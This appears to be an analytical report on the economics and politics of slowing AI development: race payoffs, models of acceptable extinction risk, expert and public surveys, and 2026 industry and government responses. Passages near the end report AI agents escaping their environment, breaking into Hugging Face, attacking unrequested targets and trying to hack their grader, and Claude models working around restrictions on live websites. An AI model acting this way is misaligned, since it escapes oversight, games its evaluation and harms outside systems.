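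Even a smaller advantage could matter, because AI might help a state locate an enemy's nuclear submarines or disable its command systems, which would make a first strike more tempting. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. But military advantage, unlike economic growth, is relative. If both sides hold back, neither falls behind, so only a state that expected to win the race gives up much.

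Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their argument in payoffs meant only to rank the outcomes. Advocates of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state gets 4 from racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the value of a mutual race to 1, because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, and the value of racing alone to 3, because they doubt it would bring a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

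That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because racing is never the worse choice with these payoffs. A state gets 3 whether it races or not if its rival holds back, but if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore still race. Mutual restraint has to offer more than this, and the authors think it could if the states cooperated through joint safety research, inspections and penalties for cheating. If that raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, a state would hold back whenever it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to do the same.

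### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones leaves rivals aside and asks what a society should do if it alone could decide. Suppose that AI raises consumption by a fraction *g* each year, but each year of using it also brings a probability δ of human extinction. Society should keep using it as long as

δ × *v*(*c*) < *g*

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, to someone whose consumption is *c*. In symbols it is *u*(*c*)/[*u*′(*c*) × *c*], the benefit of being alive for a year divided by the benefit of an extra unit of consumption times the amount consumed. American estimates put a year of life at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 per person, so *v* is now about 6.

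With *g* at 10% and δ at 1%, the first year's risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, and the gain is 10%, so the risk is worth taking. As people grow richer, they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money, so they should stop when *v* reaches 10. If δ is 2%, the first year's risk is already as bad as losing 12% of consumption, and they should never start.

When people reach that stopping point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a number called γ. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2. Jones gets very different answers with δ at 1%:

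- With γ at 1, society should use AI for 40 years. Consumption becomes 55 times as high, and the total risk of extinction is 33%.
- With γ at 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%.
- With γ at 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

The reason is easiest to see at γ = 2. If *c* is consumption relative to today's American average, the benefit of a year of life is 7 − 1/*c*. That benefit is 6 today and cannot exceed 7 however rich people become, so people who already live comfortably would be risking 6 units to gain less than 1.

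The same formula implies that poorer people should accept more risk. If everyone's consumption would grow by 10%, an American with average consumption should accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7%. Someone with half as much should accept up to 4%, and someone with twice as much only 0.8%.

### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second version of the model, the whole risk comes at once when society adopts AI. If *U*₀ is the total welfare people can expect without AI and *U*₁ what they can expect if AI succeeds, then

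highest acceptable risk = 1 − *U*₀/*U*₁

Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With γ at 2, welfare without AI (*U*₀) is 325 in the model's units. If AI raises growth to 10%, welfare rises only to 341.7, so the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, welfare rises to 458 and the acceptable risk to 29%.

| Highest acceptable risk of extinction | γ near 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
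|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

In this model, extra years of life do not lose value the way extra money does. Extinction would also take away years of life, so the years gained can be weighed directly against the years that could be lost. The median AI researcher in a large survey put the risk of extinction or a similar disaster at 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. With γ at 2 or 3, that risk is too high to accept for greater wealth but well within the limit for a doubled lifespan.

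The case for accepting a large risk therefore rests mainly on medicine. In the model, halving the death rate would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200, which no existing treatment comes close to doing. If less powerful AI could provide much of that improvement, the risk worth taking for superintelligence would be far lower.

### Gains lost for good and gains delayed

Jones compares using AI now with never using it, but recognises that waiting until AI is safer may be better. A moratorium that ends when its conditions are met gives up much less than a permanent ban. Adding a ten-year delay to his second model, with γ at 2, shows how much safer AI would have to become to justify the wait.

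If AI would halve the death rate, waiting ten years is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to below about 5%. If AI would only speed up growth, waiting ten years is worthwhile when it cuts the risk from 4% to below about 2.9%. Each year of waiting has to cut the risk by roughly half a percentage point in the first case and a tenth of a point in the second. Carlsmith's rougher calculation gave a similar range.

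Houlden also extended Jones's model, adding growth without AI and the option to pause, and found that both weaken the case for accepting risk. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on pausing. With the corrected code, some pause was best in additional cases.

Delay is costlier when AI would save lives because a society can recover postponed income, but people who die in the meantime are gone. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds his argument on those deaths, which number about 170,000 a day from all causes. He considers only people alive now and compares superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. If people have 40 years left on average, and successful superintelligence would give them 1,400 by keeping them as healthy as 20-year-olds, launching it immediately raises their life expectancy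 when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the probability that it kills everyone. This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

These limits also compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom finds that when waiting makes superintelligence safer, the best delay is usually less than ten years. The delay is longest when safety research progresses fairly slowly, because fast progress soon removes the danger and very slow progress makes waiting pointless. He favours moving quickly towards a capable system and then pausing briefly before using it fully.

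The average behind the 97% figure hides how unlikely the long life is. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years, with immediate death otherwise, averages 42 years, slightly more than 40 certain years, but few people would choose it for their children. Bostrom's later models allow for this by valuing each extra year less than the one before. The mathematician Olle Häggström remains unpersuaded. In *full speed ahead*, he reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

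Gan estimates how much customers would lose from a shorter delay. In Gan's scenario, an AI company first devotes all its computing power to safety research, then develops its models at the original pace with a smaller share of its growing stock of chips. In the more cautious version, customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services, and the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. If safety research proves as productive as the scenario assumes, customers need to lose only 4.1%. These figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

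### How much should a country spend on reducing the risk?

In a later paper, Jones assumes that society will build AI and asks how much it should pay to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per head. Americans also gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, derives this rule for the share *s* of income to spend:

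*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the remaining risk and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With deliberately low values of η = 0.01, δ = 1% and *V* = 180, the result is 1.8%.

In the main case, the risk is 1% over ten years and spending can remove at most half of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of national income. In about a third of them, the best policy is to spend nothing, because the risk is tiny or money does too little to reduce it.

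The two papers are compatible. With γ at 2, a 1% risk is well below the level at which Jones would give up AI, but reducing it is still worth a great deal of money. The output a country gives up by slowing AI down is a cost much like other safety spending, so a slowdown could be worthwhile at a risk far too small to justify a permanent ban, provided the extra time made AI safer.

### Future generations

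The spending estimates count only people alive today. Including one future generation as large as the present one raises the best level of spending from 15.8% of income to 29.5%.

In the earlier paper, giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not lengthen life. If AI halves the death rate, it rises from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. These results depend on comparing AI now with no AI ever. A delay of a few decades would give up only a small part of a very long future, so if waiting makes AI safer, people who care about future generations have a strong reason to wait.

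Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, think democratic governments should not base their policy on the distant future, because doing so would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

### Who collects the gains and who bears the danger?

Jones models society as one person who receives all the gains and bears all the danger. In reality, a few companies and governments decide, while extinction would kill everyone, and this can defeat restraint. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI project has a 1% chance of killing everyone and would bring the average citizen $30,000. If she values her life at $10 million, the risk costs her $100,000, so she would refuse. An investor who expects to gain $50 million would go ahead even if he valued his life at $1 billion,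 because the risk would then cost him $10 million.

Rivalry can change even the citizen's answer, as it did for countries A and B. If another country will build a similar system anyway, stopping the project might lower the danger by only 0.1 percentage points. That reduction is worth $10,000 to her, which is less than the $30,000 she would give up.

With γ at 2, Jones's formula implies that very rich people should be extremely cautious, because more money would hardly improve their lives. Greed therefore doesn't fully explain the investor's choice. Those who press ahead probably doubt the danger, expect someone else to build the system if they don't, or want something other than consumption, such as power or a longer life.

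Age also divides people over how much risk to accept. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. If AI would add 20 years to everyone's life, Bostrom's method puts the highest acceptable risk at 71% for an 80-year-old with eight years left and 21% for a child with 75 years left. An elderly leader who cared only about himself would want to develop AI much faster than most of the public would.

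In Gan's model of the race, three companies compete for a prize, and a catastrophe caused by any one of them destroys its value for all three. Each company has reason to hurry because it gains from arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the loss. Racing takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The 75% figure again comes from the AI Futures Project. A common rule that set the best pace for the three companies together would extend the time to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. The calculation of that pace leaves out customers and the losses of anyone outside the companies. If only one company adopted it, the others would slow down only part of the way.

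In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that competition can make companies act against their own interests. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

A government could impose a common rule, but it may face similar incentives. In Gan's more cautious plan, customers lose 13% of the value of services over five years but all of it over the first two. A politician facing an election in two years would have to defend the whole loss before voters saw any recovery.

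## Who fears an AI catastrophe, and how firmly?

A politician who asks voters to wait for better AI needs both voters and advisers to believe in the danger. Many people say AI could destroy humanity, but their answers vary with the wording of the question. The governments that would have to agree to a moratorium talk more about other dangers.

### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on expert opinion. It reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences. Participants estimated how likely AI's long-run effects were to be extremely bad. They also answered one of three questions, assigned at random, about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

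| What researchers estimated | Number who answered | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects, such as extinction, if AI outperforms people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
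| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the median answer was twice as high when the question mentioned loss of control. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. An earlier version of the paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) cites a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how Karger and colleagues asked the question. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events. The percentages are therefore rough, but many researchers clearly take the possibility seriously.

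Taking the risk of catastrophe seriously did not necessarily mean wanting to slow down. About 68% of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, and almost half of these still gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Asked what pace of progress would make them most hopeful for humanity, 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. They were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so fear of being overtaken cannot explain these answers. Some may have thought the benefits were worth the risk, or that going slower would not reduce it. The researchers agreed more about safety research, which 70% wanted society to prioritise more.

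Researchers may have become more cautious since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. The two surveys asked different questions, so they do not show how much opinion has changed.

### Did the survey create the fear it measured?

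Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the survey's questions are written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction, and so promote the idea that AI is an existential threat.

Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies to such critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Only 15% of the people she contacted took part, but the invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" rather than risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have left in protest. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that worried people did not dominate the survey. It is a weaker answer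 to Dietterich, because someone who has never thought about extinction may write 5% just to fill in the form.

A University College London survey avoided that problem by asking researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" More than 4,000 people in over 90 countries answered. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that existential risk is not the main worry for most of them. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of the researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw them as about equal and 9% saw more risks. The team collected the answers in mid-2024, before much of the recent progress in AI, and AI Impacts puts the response rate at 4%.

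Both surveys can be right, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about something that is already happening. Even in Grace and colleagues' survey, 86% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about false information, more than about any other danger. How much people worry about extinction matters as much for restraint as how likely they think it is, because people are unlikely to make sacrifices over a danger they rarely think about.

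Some samples are much less representative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience's median estimate of the risk was about 50% before the event began. People who attend an event about extinction are not typical of the public, or even of people at Harvard.

### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that would kill more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

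| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Much of the apparent disagreement about danger may therefore be disagreement about how capable AI will become. The difference is large enough to change what a government should do. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, with the speed advantage held fixed, equally matched rivals can sustain a pause at a 10% risk of disaster if the disaster would be about three times as bad as a safe win is good. At a 2% risk, it would have to be about 18 times as bad. The comparison is only a rough guide, because these forecasts cover the whole century and do not isolate the danger that racing adds.

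Some people who build AI give higher figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares his estimate with computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's (10% to 20%) and Elon Musk's (up to 20%). Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

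These people know the technology well, but they are a few individuals who chose to speak, and their estimates are no easier to check than anyone else's. Axios explains that inside a laboratory, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but the public hears it as a measured rate, like the failure rate of an aircraft.

### The case against the fear

Experts differ far more than these medians suggest. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers it effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 78% of the experts it surveyed thought AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. They might worry more if they knew more, but people who find a danger implausible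 also have little reason to read about it.

Some sceptics know the field well. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a detailed sceptical argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because companies and public bodies take a long time to adopt a new technology even after it works. That pace would give people time to respond to accidents. They distinguish a system's intelligence from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do, and think that audits, monitoring and ordinary computer security can keep people in charge. They regard catastrophic loss of control as speculative, and would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than restrict AI to a few developers, which could concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those developers' precautions.

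Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for harms that grow as people adopt AI, such as accidents in hospitals or banks. It is weaker for dangers that begin during development, because a system that can break out of a laboratory could cause harm before anyone adopts it. AI has also advanced quickly since they wrote, especially in its ability to act alone, attack computer systems and speed up AI research. Still, none of this shows that a more capable system would defeat every precaution, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people who predict catastrophe have to argue for that separately.

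Other sceptics doubt the motives behind the warnings. Hubinger's statement came weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and some people took it for marketing. A warning of extinction does suggest that the product is powerful, though it is an unusual way to sell shares.

### What the public fears

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a September poll for Politico in which 17% of Americans thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Another 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Earlier polls also found widespread fear, including a 2025 poll for Yahoo News described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Also in September, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked about the pace of AI development. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing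 too fast* (2026) reports the results.

| Date | Pollster and number of American adults | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | YouGov | At least somewhat concerned that AI could cause extinction | 43% |
| October 2025 | YouGov, 1,770 | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Public First, 2,064 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
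| 24–28 September 2026 | AP-NORC, 2,140 | AI is developing too fast | 64% |

The first three figures rise over time, but the questions are too different to establish a trend. For example, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might call that a moderate risk without calling extinction likely.

People also don't seem to treat these answers as precise probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, members of the public gave a median 35% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. Experts said 62% and superforecasters 70%. The public thought this smaller disaster less likely than experts did, even though a majority of Americans see a real risk that AI will kill everyone.

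Chinese people appear more hopeful about AI than Americans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, reported in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. But Ipsos asked about current products, and people who like those may still fear superintelligence. Ipsos's Chinese respondents are also more urban and better educated than the country as a whole.

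### Would voters pay for a slowdown?

Fear of AI crosses party lines in the United States. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

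Voters put human control ahead of the race with China. But they could call every goal important without having to choose between them, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. A truck driver who told the Associated Press that his greatest concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks might support a slowdown, but he would want different rules from someone who fears extinction. He would have little reason to care about a moratorium on superintelligence that still allowed self-driving trucks.

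The Politico poll came closer to asking about a sacrifice by having respondents choose between pausing development because AI is already "good enough" and continuing because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Of all respondents, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk of destruction, at least 15% of all respondents saw that risk but did not choose a pause. Among Trump voters, 60% saw at least a moderate risk and 44% wanted a pause.

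Even this question omitted the possible downsides of a pause, such as lost income, delayed medicines or a Chinese lead. Calling AI good enough also implies that people would hardly miss what they gave up. Support might fall if the question included these downsides, as cooperation did in the laboratory games when safety became more expensive. A useful poll would vary the length of the pause, the income lost and whether China also paused, to show how support changes.

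People's behaviour is not much better evidence of what they would give up. In the Yahoo News poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and SmarterArticles raises the question of how the same population can fear destruction and keep using the technology. One person who gives up a chatbot loses something useful and barely changes the danger, so the same person could sensibly keep using it and still vote for a rule that bound everyone.

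### What American and Chinese officials fear

President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction and opposes slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. But after visiting Beijing in May 2026, he told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, though they were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other". Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* also quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries would discuss how to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

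American policy has followed the same priorities. In June, Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily give the government early access to their most advanced models, mainly for cybersecurity. The same month, the government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Both measures deal with what people might do with AI, and neither limits how capable American companies can make it.

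In September the Treasury answered calls for a slowdown by saying "We can't pause", because "the Chinese won't pause", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That reason fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust game, so it doesn't show whether the administration would stop if it were sure China had.

Chinese officials have said little in public about which dangers worry them most. When the Foreign Ministry announced the new dialogue in May, its spokesman talked about promoting the development and governance of AI. Scholars at a Fudan University centre for AI governance in Shanghai were more specific. Their *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) says that AI's dangers could become real without proper management and that no country would be immune. It cites a Wall Street Journal report that the two governments were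 considering three risks for their agenda: advanced models that fail or escape control, autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably, and large attacks by terrorists or criminals using openly available models.

The two governments can therefore at least discuss loss of control. But the Fudan scholars do not speak for China's leaders, and they wrote in English for a foreign audience. They also stressed that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7% by March 2026. A government that believes it has nearly caught up may be especially reluctant to stop.

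The United States and China's fear of each other has shaped even their talks about shared dangers. At their first official AI dialogue in 2024, the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American limits on chip exports. Some American analysts suspect that China wants further talks mainly to gain time to catch up.

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) is more optimistic. It finds that governments with very different political systems worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. Loss of control is the most disputed of the four. The others mainly concern misuse, which gives a government less reason to stop making its own models more powerful.

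Specialists below the top level may be more worried than their leaders. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, published a survey titled *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. Most respondents expected AI at roughly human level within a few years and superintelligence soon after, and a sizable minority feared that humans would lose control of it. But expecting superintelligence soon can also increase the fear of falling behind. The institute's full report, *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), warns that officials who misjudge AI may treat it as a war-winning weapon.

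### Do warning incidents change minds?

Some of the failures people had predicted began to happen on a small scale in 2026. OpenAI agents left the environment they were supposed to work in and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused some development of advanced models. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

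It is hard to tell how much such incidents have changed public opinion, because none of the polls above repeated an earlier question. Support for restraint was already high before 2026. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys in which about 60% of Americans backed a six-month pause in 2023 and 64% said in 2025 that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, was responsible for some of this polling, though a Reuters/Ipsos poll gave similar results.

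In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. A poll published the next day, reported by Common Dreams, found that 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported an AI bill from two progressive lawmakers. Most respondents had presumably answered before they heard of Coxon, so the alarm that followed cannot explain that support. The Politico poll came within a week of the resignation, when people may have been most worried.

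Researchers' fear of AI catastrophe has not grown, even as they have come to expect faster progress. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and researchers' forecast for when AI would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Yet the share who gave at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes fell from 48% to 38%. The median estimate of that chance has been 5% since 2016.

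Incidents may not persuade sceptics, partly because the same event can fit both views. Suppose one official thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence would escape control, and another thinks the chance is 1%. If both think an incident like the one at Hugging Face is twice as likely if that danger is real, the first should raise the estimate to 18% and the second to 2%. But if the second official thinks such incidents are just as likely without the danger, because all new software has faults, that official's estimate should stay at 1%. An observation a hundred times as likely if the danger is real would raise the two estimates from 10% and 1% to 92% and 50%.

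The fear of AI catastrophe rests on a forecast. The fear of nuclear war had more direct evidence, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki left no doubt about what an atomic bomb does to a city. So did concern about the ozone hole, once scientists had measured the chlorine and confirmed the cause. The AI incidents so far support only the early steps of the forecast. They show that AI agents sometimes get around limits and that developers do not always foresee it, but not that a much more capable system would do the same in a way nobody could reverse. Because people contained the damage each time, a sceptic can even count the incidents as evidence that ordinary precautions work.

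Governments signed the ozone treaty before scientists had confirmed what caused the hole, so a forecast can be enough to prompt restraint when restraint gives up little. When it gives up more, they may wait for a worse accident. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts think one is likely, and they give even odds that if an AI event kills 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage by 2050, it will happen by 2035. Some of the institute's forecasters expect smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a global one can occur. Whether they do would depend on the cause. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and a government could respond to a cyberattack by tightening security or by building stronger AI to defend itself.

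## What did companies and governments do when alarm rose in 2026?

The actions of the leading companies and governments in 2026, as the people building AI grew more alarmed, are a better test than polls of whether fear can outweigh large gains. People can tell a pollster that AI is frightening without giving anything up.

In January Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that very powerful AI might be only a year or two away and could be the most serious threat to national security in a century. Yet he called stopping or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the method for building it is simple, so if one company held back, others would build the same systems nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. He saw no way to persuade those countries to stop, because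 AI has so much economic and military value and enforcement is so weak.

Tan's model, in which fear of a shared disaster makes no difference, rests on the same assumption about rivals. But Amodei allowed for two exceptions. Democracies could gain a few years by denying their rivals advanced chips, and spend some of that time building AI more carefully. He also thought much stronger action might eventually be warranted if there were better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" than he had in January.

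### What had changed by September

By the summer, many people who build AI wanted at least the means to slow down. In June, Anthropic wrote that the ability to slow global AI development would "likely be a good thing", according to To Vima. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. It said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to do so alone. Players face that pressure in both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust game, and in either they would welcome a reliable way to bind everybody.

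Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in the second week of September. He said that the people developing AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade (quoted in Trent 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*). His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed.

A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for companies to improve their models more slowly. One of his two reasons for changing his mind was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

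Amodei's other reason was that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

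He had seen little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because the models then were too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers need to study. But he thought an extra year or two with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

### What the essay asked for

Amodei proposed three steps and attached different conditions to each:

- **Evaluators inside the companies.** Outside experts would have the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
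- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
- **Coordination with authoritarian governments.** Democracies would attempt this as far as possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

He believed coordination could give companies more time without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the American lead. He did not ask anyone to halt training.

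Amodei's September essay differed less from his January one than the headlines suggested. In January he already wanted democracies to use their lead to be more careful, under common rules. In September he added urgency, an immediate commitment by his own company, and a cautious attempt at coordination with China. He seems to have followed the evidence standard he had described, since new evidence of danger led him to ask for more.

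The democracies' lead may be too short for this plan, however. Amodei wanted an extra year or two, but he has also said that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Unless chip controls made that lead much longer, the democracies could not slow down by two years on their own and stay ahead. To slow down for that long, they would probably need China to slow down too.

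### Rivals agreed and Washington refused

Amodei's competitors responded within hours. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should control its pace and said his company would also admit outside evaluators. He told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing its AI development, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also agreed. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) records one prominent dissenter, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had objected to a slowdown two days before the essay appeared.

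Some people distrusted the agreement. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Musk also had a commercial interest in good relations with Anthropic, a major customer for his data centres. But rivals rarely agree publicly that their main product is improving too fast, and this agreement answers part of the January argument, in which Amodei said that other companies would carry on if one stopped. The heads of those companies now said that they would like to slow down too, although none of them promised to slow down by a specific amount.

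President Trump responded with a series of Truth Social posts that returned to the importance of winning. Leavy agreed in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). Parekh later summed up the official reaction in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) as Washington calling the proposal a hoax. The Treasury argued that America could not pause because China would not. That objection concerns rivals, whereas someone who thinks the danger is a hoax would see no reason to stop even if China did.

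### Was it legal to agree?

Unlike governments, the companies also faced American antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. A joint promise to delay better models could look like such an agreement. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

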